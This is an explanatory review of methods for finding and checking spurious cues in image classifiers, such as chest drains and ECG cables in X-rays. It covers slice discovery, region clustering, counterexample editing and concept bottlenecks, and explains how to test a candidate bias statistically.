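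Here $p_i$ is the classifier's confidence that image *i* shows the disease, and $y_i$ is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. For a diseased patient, a confidence of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum and a confidence of 0.6 adds 0.16, though both count as correct at the usual threshold of 0.5. The researchers resample each cluster and allow for the uncertainty in its score, to avoid choosing one that looks extreme by chance.

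For pneumothorax, existing annotations showed that the best and worst clusters differed in how often the images contained a chest drain. This suggested a reason why classifiers in earlier research had performed differently on men and women even after training on equal numbers of each. In the CheXpert collection, 23.0% of the men without pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 14.7% of the women. The area under the ROC curve differed significantly between the sexes, but not when both had the same share of drains in the test set. Drains seem to explain much of the gap, although with only ten resampled splits of the data, a small remaining gap could have gone unnoticed.

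The result for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, is a better test of discovery because nobody had annotated the cue. The researchers looked at the best and worst clusters and noticed ECG cables, the wires of a heart monitor. They then labelled 100 random images from each cluster:

| Images | Cables in the best cluster | Cables in the worst cluster |
|---|---|---|
| With atelectasis | 99% | 50% |
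| Without atelectasis | 10% | 95% |

We would expect this pattern from a classifier that treats cables as a sign of disease. Radiologists tend to leave monitor leads out of their reports, so a search of reports could easily have missed them. However, the researchers were not medical experts, and they labelled the images after forming their hypothesis. Patients on a monitor are also likely to be sicker, so the classifier could be responding to something else that accompanies the cables.

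Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, used Domino's mixture model without its phrases or the true labels, so that a hospital could apply it to new, undiagnosed images. Calculating each cluster's accuracy still requires labels. In a test with two artificial cues, the method recovered the effect of a hospital tag without using information about which images had the tag. Comparing images by the other cue, which was annotated, missed the much larger performance gap that the tag caused.

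On real X-rays, where the task was to detect an enlarged heart, the method repeatedly found clusters on which the classifier was less than 60% accurate, while its accuracy on most clusters was around 90%. None of the 20 recorded attributes revealed a group with accuracy that low. The original CLIP worked about as well as a medical version, so forming clusters seems to require less specialised training than describing them.

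The most extreme result came from skin images, where one cluster contained 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions and the classifier was 5% accurate. That figure is less informative than it looks because the clustering gave heavy weight to the classifier's predictions. If the classifier had labeled every lesion in this cluster malignant, its accuracy would have been 17 out of 738, or 2.3%. The cluster may be little more than a collection of false alarms, which any classifier for a rare disease will produce.

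The clusters also had no names. Bissoto and colleagues compared them with the recorded attributes and found that the skin clusters matched the size and colour of the lesion. The X-ray clusters did not match age, sex or ethnicity, so someone would have to look at the X-rays to find out what the weak clusters had in common.

### Looking for regions instead of whole images

Whole images in a cluster can share many features. To narrow the search, *RaVL* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024) cuts each image into regions and clusters the regions, so flowers might form one cluster and butterflies another. It examines CLIP-type models used as classifiers.

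It first checks whether a cluster contributes to errors. Suppose a model labels a photograph of a bird among flowers "butterfly". RaVL finds the region that best matches the word "butterfly", and if it is a flower, the error counts against the flower cluster. RaVL discards clusters that account for less than a quarter of the relevant errors in every class. It ranks the rest by how much accuracy changes with the feature. For one class, the measure is

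$$G = \frac{2\min(n_{\text{in}}, n_{\text{out}})}{n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}}}\,(p_{\text{in}} - p_{\text{out}})$$

where $n_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{in}}$ are the number of images with the feature and the accuracy on them, and $n_{\text{out}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the same for images without it. In a class of 100 images, a 50-point gap counts as 0.4 if 40 images contain the feature, but only 0.01 if a single image does. This avoids the trouble that B2T has with keywords from a single caption.

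Varma and colleagues tested RaVL on 654 models that had learned a planted correlation. They measured the share of the top cluster's ten most typical regions that showed the planted feature (Precision@10). RaVL averaged 61.8% overall and 91.1% on the 168 models with the strongest correlations. The paper's headline figure, a 191% improvement over the closest baseline, compares RaVL with regions in random order, which scored 21.2%. None of the four other methods beat random order overall, though one reached 42.0% on the strongest correlations. Three of the four were designed for whole images, not regions. All the methods received the true outlines of the objects, which a user would normally have to get from imperfect software.

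RaVL found more plausible cues in models that other groups had released. A CLIP model recognised fast food restaurants 48.2 percentage points more often when the picture included a shop sign, and a medical model recognised enlarged hearts 15.3 points more often when the X-ray showed metal clips on the patient's clothing. A person has to look at the regions to name each cue and to judge whether the model should use it, since a sign is reasonable evidence of a restaurant but a clip on a shirt has nothing to do with the heart.

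### Asking people what a single feature responds to

All the methods so far compare accuracy between groups of images, so they can miss a shortcut that rarely causes mistakes in the available data. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) started from the network's features instead. They used a network trained to resist tiny deliberate changes to its input, because its features tend to correspond to things people can recognise. For each class, they multiplied each feature's average value by its weight in the final layer and kept the five features with the highest products.

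This gave 1,160 features, five for each of 232 ImageNet classes. Five crowd workers examined each feature using the five images that activated it most, heat maps of the relevant regions, and versions of the images altered to strengthen the feature. They then decided whether it showed the main object, a separate object or the background. Features were counted as spurious if the majority chose a separate object or the background, which happened for 160 features in 93 classes. All five features were spurious for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt".

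Adebayo and colleagues found that heat maps alone are a poor way to discover an unknown cue, but Singla and Feizi used them to set up a direct test. They added noise to the highlighted regions and measured how much an ordinary network's accuracy fell. The network recognised 95.4% of drakes (male ducks), but it relied strongly on their surroundings. Noise on a spurious region such as the water lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on a part of the bird lowered it by at most 4.6.

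The approach takes a lot of work, needing 5,800 judgements to cover less than a quarter of the ImageNet classes. It can also miss a cue that only the ordinary network uses, because the features come from a different network. Singla and Feizi add that it may not work for attributes such as gender, which a heat map can't isolate.

### Editing an image until the answer changes

Editing images can expose a cue that isn't confined to one region. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, use an image generator to make small changes to a picture until the classifier switches its answer. A teacher, who may be a person, then compares the two pictures. If the change affected what defines the class, the classifier was right to switch. If not, the edited picture goes into the classifier's training data with its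 original label.

One of their datasets shows follicles, the structures that contain egg cells, in the ovaries of rats. The task is to tell growing follicles from dormant ones by the layers of cells inside them. But growing follicles are usually larger, and size alone would correctly classify 1,235 of the 1,507 images, or 82%. When the researchers edited the images, the follicles changed size before the classifier switched its answer. A heat map would have highlighted the follicle whether the classifier relied on its size or its cells.

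After retraining, average accuracy across the four combinations of size and type rose from 65.9% to 83.9%, compared with 79.8% for the best competing method, which used the true group labels. Unlike B2T and the clustering methods, this method also works when the training data contain no exceptions to the correlation, because editing can create them.

In most of the experiments, though, the teacher was a second network trained on data without the correlation. Anyone who had such a network could use it in place of the faulty one. Bender and colleagues used human teachers only on simple pictures of squares, where they also improved the classifier. The result also depends heavily on the image editor. Accuracy on the squares rose from 51.1% to 94.5% with the preferred editor but did not rise with two of the other three.

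No stage requires words, because the teacher only has to accept or reject each change. Someone would have to look through the edited pictures to describe the bias in writing.

### Generating images from nothing

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) examines a classifier without using any of its images. A language model fills the gaps in a sentence, an image generator draws the result, and the method adjusts the words until the pictures strongly activate one class. A vision-language model then captions 50 of these pictures, and a further prompt turns the captions into a report on the classifier's biases.

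Every stage except the classifier's response therefore involves language. The language model has to produce a word for the cue, the generator has to draw it, and the captioner has to include it in the caption. The language model probably wouldn't produce a word for a hospital's own X-ray tag.

To test the reports, Carnemolla and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish people in their twenties from people in their fifties, once with balanced data and once with too many men in the younger group. They compared each report with one based on the real training images. The similarity averaged 0.92 out of 1 for the biased classifier and 0.88 for the balanced one. Both scores may be high mostly because any two reports on faces of a given age resemble each other. Adding a report's main cue to the image prompt made the classifier respond more strongly, which is more convincing evidence for the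 reports.

### Tracing errors through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts, such as "black bill", and then computes its label from them alone. CB-SLICE, a three-step method by Konforti and colleagues, uses this design to connect each group of errors to the concepts behind it.

First, it finds the concepts that most affect the misclassified images. It sets each concept to absent and then to present, and measures how far the predicted label probabilities move:

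$$T_i = (1 - \hat{c}_i)\, D_{\text{KL}}(\hat{y}_{c_i = 0} \,\Vert\, \hat{y}) + \hat{c}_i\, D_{\text{KL}}(\hat{y}_{c_i = 1} \,\Vert\, \hat{y})$$

Here $\hat{c}_i$ is the predicted probability of concept *i*, $\hat{y}$ is the original set of label probabilities, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. CB-SLICE keeps the ten highest-scoring concepts for each class. The models in the experiments treat any concept above 0.5 as present, so setting it to present changes nothing and only the first term contributes to the score. That term's weight is 0.45 for a concept with a probability of 0.55, but 0.05 for one at 0.95. The score therefore favours concepts the model is unsure about, and it could overlook one that the model gets confidently wrong.

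Second, CB-SLICE clusters the misclassified images by their scores on these concepts. Extra terms encourage the images in each cluster to share the same true concepts and the same mistaken ones. Third, CB-SLICE changes each concept again and measures how much this affects an image's membership of its cluster. The most influential concepts become the cluster's keywords, and CB-SLICE notes whether the model predicted each one correctly.

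Konforti and colleagues compared Precision@10 on four datasets. These results are for models that learned the concepts first and the labels afterwards. In MNIST-Sum, the classifier adds two handwritten digits, and the planted cue is the colour red. GEORGE clusters the network's features within each class, Spotlight looks for dense regions with many errors, and K-means is a basic clustering algorithm.

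| Dataset | K-means | Spotlight | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Domino | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| CelebA | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| MetaShift | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| MNIST-Sum | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.95 |

When the models learned concepts and labels together, CB-SLICE scored 0.83, 0.84, 0.91 and 1.00.

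Part of CB-SLICE's lead comes from clustering only the errors. The group sizes and accuracies for Waterbirds imply that about 28 of the 31 misclassified landbirds were on water and about 23 of the 84 misclassified waterbirds were on land. Ten random errors from each class would therefore score about 0.59, well above every other method except Domino. Domino was also at a disadvantage because the researchers' selection rule gave it four clusters on Waterbirds instead of its usual 25, while CB-SLICE had ten.

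Konforti and colleagues compared CB-SLICE's keywords for selected clusters with those from B2T and Domino. For a group of landbirds on water, B2T and Domino returned background words such as "beach" and "ocean". CB-SLICE's keywords included "medium size", which the model had wrongly predicted. About 94% of medium-sized birds in the data are waterbirds. The background alone could not explain the errors, because the model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly. For a group of misclassified women in CelebA, B2T returned "native" and Domino returned "man", neither of which explains much.

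CB-SLICE can also separate errors in reading digits from errors in predicting their sum. It found images of the digits 3 and 3 where the model had misread the right-hand digit as a 2. In other images, the model had read both digits correctly as 1 but still got the sum wrong, because that pair rarely appeared in training without the colour red. Captions could not distinguish these errors, since they describe the picture and not the model's intermediate steps.

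However, these explanations can only use concepts from a list of named ones, and that list already included the known cues. For Waterbirds, the researchers added four backgrounds to 112 bird features. The method also requires a bottleneck model, which may fail differently from the network in use. In the table, the bottleneck model recognised 47.7% of waterbirds on land, while an ordinary network recognised 75.0%. Finding a bias in the bottleneck model is a reason to check the network in use, but doesn't show that it has the same bias.

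### What each route requires

| Route | What must exist beforehand | Automatic name? | Remaining human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata with LADDER | Recorded fields | Yes | Judging whether the attribute is a shortcut |
| Image-only clustering | Images with known labels | No | Finding what a cluster has in common, then labelling samples |
| RaVL | A CLIP-type model, labelled images, a way to outline regions | No | Naming and judging the regions |
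| Salient ImageNet | A network with recognisable features | No | Judging every feature |
| Image editing | Images and a good editor for that kind of image | No | Accepting or rejecting each change |
| DEXTER | An image generator that knows the subject | Yes | Checking the report |
| CB-SLICE | A concept bottleneck model and labelled concepts | Yes | Compiling the concepts, then reading the keywords |

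The three routes that name a bias automatically all rely on an existing vocabulary of database fields, listed concepts or words that a generator can turn into images. The other four can reveal a cue that nobody listed, but a person has to recognise it, much as Clarify's users did when they wrote their own descriptions. Anyone who knows what ECG cables are can see them in an image, but a difference in pixel statistics between two scanners might form an equally clear cluster and still be invisible to that person.

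## How can one tell whether a named bias is real?

A candidate such as "forest" for misclassified waterbirds can stand for three different claims. It may mean only that the word fits the images the classifier got wrong. It may mean that the classifier does worse on waterbirds in forests than on other waterbirds. Or it may mean that the forest causes the errors, so that the classifier would recognise the same bird on a lake. These claims need different evidence:

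| Claim | Supporting evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The word fits the failed images | CLIP score, frequency in captions | The classifier may get most other images with the attribute right |
| The classifier does worse when the attribute is present (or absent) | Error rates on a fair sample of images with and without it | Something that accompanies the attribute may cause the errors |
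| The attribute causes the errors | Changing only the attribute and watching the prediction | The change may have altered something else |

A description can fit a slice perfectly without identifying a real bias, as an example from *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) shows. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of zebras photographed with people. A slice discovery method looks for errors, so it may return only the other 10%. "Zebras with people" describes that slice perfectly, and the classifier's accuracy on it is zero, but the classifier may have no particular trouble with photographs of zebras with people.

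### When a correlated attribute takes the blame

In 2017, researchers used portraits from the websites of six parliaments in Scandinavia and Africa to test three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. The programs made far more mistakes on dark-skinned women than on other groups. The cause could be skin colour, which is the obvious explanation, or hair length. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* that the two go together in these portraits, because almost none of the light-skinned women have short hair. A program that took short hair as a sign of a man would make most of its mistakes on dark-skinned women, even if it ignored skin colour.

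To separate the two, Balakrishnan and colleagues used an image generator to make grids of artificial faces. A grid might vary hair length in one direction and skin tone in the other while keeping the rest of the face as similar as possible. Generators rarely change one attribute without changing others, so the researchers had people rate the images and allowed for the remaining differences in their analysis.

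The researchers applied both kinds of test to two classifiers of their own. On portraits like the parliamentary ones, the classifiers seemed biased by gender and skin colour. On the artificial faces, the biases came from gender, hair length, age and facial hair. The higher error rate for dark-skinned women was therefore real, but skin colour was probably the wrong explanation. Someone who acted on that explanation might collect more photographs of dark-skinned women when the classifier needed more photographs of women with short hair. The commercial programs may work differently, so their errors may have had other causes.

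### What the usual scores measure

Precision@10 scores each known slice by its best-matching candidate and ignores the others, so a method can raise its score by returning more candidates, even random ones. Suppose a known slice makes up 20% of the images and a method returns random groups of ten. With two groups, the better one contains 2.7 members of the slice on average, for a score of 0.27. With 25 groups, the best contains 4.7 on average, for a score of 0.47.

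The score also covers only the ten most typical images in a candidate slice. When Konforti and colleagues ran Domino on an ordinary Waterbirds network, it scored 0.53, but only 5% of the images in the matching clusters belonged to the known slices. The clusters were probably few and large, which would help explain the low percentage. Still, a user who looked beyond the ten most typical images would have seen mostly birds unrelated to the bias.

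The CLIP score has a different weakness. CLIP learned from captions, so it may be poor at recognising whatever captions leave out. If few captions in its training data mentioned leg rings, "leg ring" could score near zero even if every misclassified bird wore one.

A wrong keyword can also score well. Kim and colleagues ran B2T on a set of photographs, half of which had artificial snow added. The keyword "rain falling" scored 2.58, higher than "snow" at 1.83, and the classifier recognised only 0.9% of the images with "rain falling" in the caption, compared with 64.6% of all the images. The captioner had presumably mistaken the artificial snow for rain. The images were hard for the classifier, but a user who relied on these two measures and collected photographs of rainy days would be fixing the wrong problem.

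Better worst-group accuracy after retraining is at best indirect evidence that a named bias is real. B2T's retraining reached 90.37% worst-group accuracy on CelebA with the keyword "man", and 90.00% when Kim and colleagues added the nonsense keyword "face", a difference well within the variation between runs. They explain that a meaningless keyword divides the images more or less at random and so doesn't affect the retraining. This helps users who want a better classifier without vetting every keyword, but it also means that a good result doesn't show which keywords on the list name real biases.

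Kim and colleagues didn't try "face" without "man", which would have shown how much of the gain depends on a meaningful keyword. Some of it may not, since in the experiments with Clarify, giving both classes equal weight achieved more than half of the gain on CelebA without naming any bias. A useful control would be to retrain the classifier with random groups of the same sizes and see how much of the improvement remains.

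### Tests with cues that are hard to name

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from datasets whose biases the researchers knew beforehand. Those biases, such as water, gender and chest tubes, also have ordinary names that captioners, radiologists and language models routinely use. As recently as 2026, *UNBOX*, which examines classifiers using only their output probabilities, was tested for bias discovery on CelebA and Waterbirds. Success on these datasets shows that a method can find a familiar cue, but it is weak evidence that the method can find cues such as scanner noise, an unusual texture or the position of an object.

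Plumb and colleagues built a harder test, SpotCheck, from artificial pictures of squares, circles, rectangles and text. The classifier has to decide whether a picture contains a square. The researchers gave it one to three blindspots, each created by mislabelling every training image that had a certain combination of features, such as a large blue square next to a striped circle. The resulting networks were about 99% accurate outside the blindspots and almost always wrong inside them. Because the researchers knew every blindspot, they could count false alarms as well as discoveries.

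A candidate matched a blindspot if at least 80% of the candidate's images belonged to it, and a method discovered a blindspot if its matching candidates together covered at least 80% of that blindspot. Candidates that matched no blindspot were false discoveries. The researchers also planted blindspots in classifiers for COCO photographs, where they relaxed both thresholds to 50%. They couldn't count false discoveries there, because a classifier trained on real photographs may have weaknesses that nobody planted.

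| Method | Blindspots discovered, artificial pictures | False discoveries, artificial pictures | Blindspots discovered, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |

PlaneSpot, the researchers' own method, reduces the classifier's features to two dimensions before clustering them. Even this method missed about half of the blindspots in photographs. The false discovery rates make the methods look somewhat better than they are, because they leave out cases in which a method found no blindspot.

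All four methods did worse when the definition of a blindspot included the square's position (above or below the middle of the picture). They also did worse when a classifier had several blindspots, whereas earlier tests had mostly used one. The methods only had to group the images, so any difficulty in describing the groups would add to these failures. Plumb and colleagues caution that blindspots created with wrong labels may differ from those that arise naturally, and a classifier that has learned wrong labels is not quite the same as one that relies on a shortcut.

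Results on texture are similar. *ConceptScope* (2025) looks for biases in datasets by splitting CLIP's image vectors into concepts. These concepts predicted labels less well on collections of textures and facial emotions than on general photographs, which the paper attributes to the limits of what CLIP encodes. LADDER's success with the yellow and red boxes is an exception, but it relied on unusually detailed captions.

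### What people conclude from the output

A person usually has to interpret what a method returns. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how well people do this. They trained a network to detect objects in COCO photographs and ran Domino and PlaneSpot on five kinds of object, including giraffes, skis and broccoli. Fifteen computer science students then looked at groups of 20 images from one class. Each group came from Domino, PlaneSpot or a random sample of the network's errors. For each group, the students described where they thought the network did badly and marked the images that fit their description.

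The students wrote 180 descriptions. To check each one, the researchers used CLIP to search for matching images, inspected the results by hand and measured the network's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on these images was at least 20 percentage points lower than its accuracy on the class. They found enough matching images, at least 15, to check 136 of the descriptions.

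| Source of the images | Images that fit the description (of 20) | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 8.8 | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 12.8 | 49% |
| Domino | 12.9 | 73% |

Domino clearly helped, but PlaneSpot's lead over random errors was small enough to be due to chance. Even with Domino, about a quarter of the descriptions that could be checked were wrong. The true share may be higher, because the researchers took the matching images from the same test set that Domino had searched for errors, so some of those images may have come from the slice itself.

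A description that fit most of the images in a slice was no more likely to be correct. For Domino and PlaneSpot slices, 60% of the descriptions that fit at least 15 of the 20 images were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions. Johnson and colleagues suggest the same explanation as in the zebra example, that the algorithms pick out the errors within a group, which makes the whole group look difficult. This result undermines the practice, used in many papers on slice discovery, of judging a slice by whether its images obviously belong together.

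People also disagreed about what they saw. Three students described each slice, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, including one that showed broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the slices, they gave three different descriptions.

Adebayo and colleagues studied a related problem in their experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Besides heat maps, the researchers tested a method that measures the influence of concepts named in advance and one that shows the most influential training images. The median ratings were:

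| Explanation | Sound network, no warning | Defective network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Defective network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Even without a warning about possible spurious cues, users of heat maps and named concepts gave the defective network a median rating one point lower than the sound network's, so these explanations may have raised some doubts. Only users of named concepts who had been warned gave a median rating below 3, the middle of the scale.

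*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a common score for comparing how well different kinds of explanation reveal unknown cues. It is more optimistic, arguing that some kinds may be effective. A high score would still not show whether a busy practitioner would notice the cue.

In *Interactive Discovery and Exploration of Visual Bias in Generative Text-to-Image Models* (2025), experts explored generated pictures and named biases themselves. The study then rechecked 20 of these biases on 50 new pictures each, using a separate classifier for age, gender and race. The new pictures guard against patterns that appeared by chance in the first set. But the classifier could check only biases that matched its categories, so it could not check "bright colors", one of the experts' more original findings.

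### Checking a candidate

The safest approach is to split the labelled images into two sets before looking at any of them, then use one set to propose biases and the other to test the few that seem worth pursuing. An example shows what can go wrong if the same images are used for both.

Suppose a classifier recognises 75% of the waterbirds in a test set, and B2T returns 20 keywords that have nothing to do with the errors. Each keyword appears in eight captions. On average, six of those eight images will be correctly classified, but the number varies by chance. The probability that a particular keyword has three or fewer is

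$$\sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{8}{k}\,0.75^{k}\;0.25^{\,8-k} \approx 0.0273$$

This is small for one keyword, but there are 20. If they are independent, the probability that it happens to at least one of them is

$$1-(1-0.0273)^{20}\approx 0.43$$

There is a 43% chance that the list contains a keyword with an accuracy of 37.5% or less, half that of the class, even though no bias exists. That keyword, say "dock", would probably look like the most important finding on the list. The real risk may be higher, because B2T takes its keywords from the captions of misclassified images, which favours words that happen to appear there.

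Two simple calculations would expose the problem. A 95% confidence interval for three correct answers out of eight runs from about 9% to 76%, which includes the class's accuracy of 75%. Testing 20 keywords also requires stronger evidence for each, so the Bonferroni correction divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by 20, which gives 0.0025. The probability for "dock" is 0.0273, which is above that threshold. It would have needed at least seven errors in its eight images to pass.

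A smaller drop in a larger group can be much better evidence. If "forest" appeared in 100 captions and the classifier got 60 of those images right, the interval would run from about 50% to 70%. The probability of a result that low by chance would be about 0.0007, so "forest" would pass.

The same reasoning applies to Kim and colleagues' list for waterbirds, although the list doesn't give the number of images per keyword. Accuracy for "branch" is 35.7%, which requires at least 14 images, with five classified correctly. Even with only 14 images, the probability is about 0.002, just below the threshold. Accuracy for "area" is 0.0%, which looks far worse but could come from a single image.

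The correction for multiple testing has to count every keyword tried. Running B2T on all 1,000 ImageNet classes produces up to 20,000 keywords, which lowers the significance threshold to 0.0000025. With only 50 validation images per class, few real biases could pass. Testing a shortlist on new images is more practical because the correction only has to cover the shortlist.

Parent and colleagues ran such a retest. They resampled a collection of faces 1,000 times and kept attributes whose 95% interval excluded zero, then repeated the search on a second collection of faces. Of the 15 associations they could compare, 14 had the same direction, but most were weaker. For one CLIP model, pictures with the attribute "shirt" were overrepresented among the top results for "person" by 6.1 percentage points in the first collection and 0.4 in the second. Some shrinkage is normal, because chance usually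 inflates the associations that look strongest in one sample.

A person should check whether the attribute is present in the new images, because captioning errors can create a gap or hide one. Even human annotations can be unreliable. *Slicing Through Bias* reports that two sets of annotations for the NIH X-rays give significantly different figures for how often patients with pneumothorax had chest drains.

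It also helps to check how errors change with the degree of an attribute. *GH-ESD* (2025), a method for tasks such as object detection, counts a hypothesis as a systematic weakness only if errors become more frequent as the hypothesis applies more strongly. A waterbird classifier that relies on the background should do worse as forest fills more of the picture. A steady trend is less likely to be an accident than a single gap in error rates, but it could still come from something else that increases with the forest, such as shade.

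To find out whether the attribute causes the errors, researchers have to change it and leave everything else alone. Adebayo and colleagues did this by adding their cues to clean images. They counted a network as normal only if fewer than 10% of its answers switched, and set the threshold for a defective one at 85%. Many real classifiers will fall between these limits, so researchers should compare the answers image by image.

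Suppose someone replaces the background with forest in 200 pictures of waterbirds. The classifier now gets 18 pictures wrong that it had right, and four right that it had wrong. Accuracy falls by only seven percentage points, but if the forest had no effect and changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of 0.4%. Pasting birds onto any new background could also leave traces that affect the classifier, so a second set with a different lake background would show how much the editing itself matters.

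*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) automates part of this work. A language model proposes several explanations for a classifier's behaviour, runs experiments, and revises them based on the images and the classifier's confidence. The model's instructions suggest categories to consider, such as settings, demographic groups and lighting, so it may be less likely to test cues outside them.

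When editing isn't practical, researchers can compare images that are alike in other respects. Classifiers for chest X-rays often perform differently on men and women, and one suggested reason was that breast tissue leaves the lungs underexposed. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias …* and concluded that the main causes were in the datasets, not anatomy. *Slicing Through Bias* later identified one such cause for pneumothorax by comparing groups of men and women with equal shares of chest drains. Matching is weaker evidence than editing because it controls only for recorded attributes.

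The last step is for someone who knows the field to judge whether the classifier should be using the attribute. Adebayo and colleagues define a spurious signal as one with no meaningful connection to the process that produces the data, and say that deciding whether a signal qualifies ultimately takes domain expertise. Because the students in Johnson and colleagues' study so often described the same slice differently, it would make sense to ask at least two experts and have them write their answers separately.
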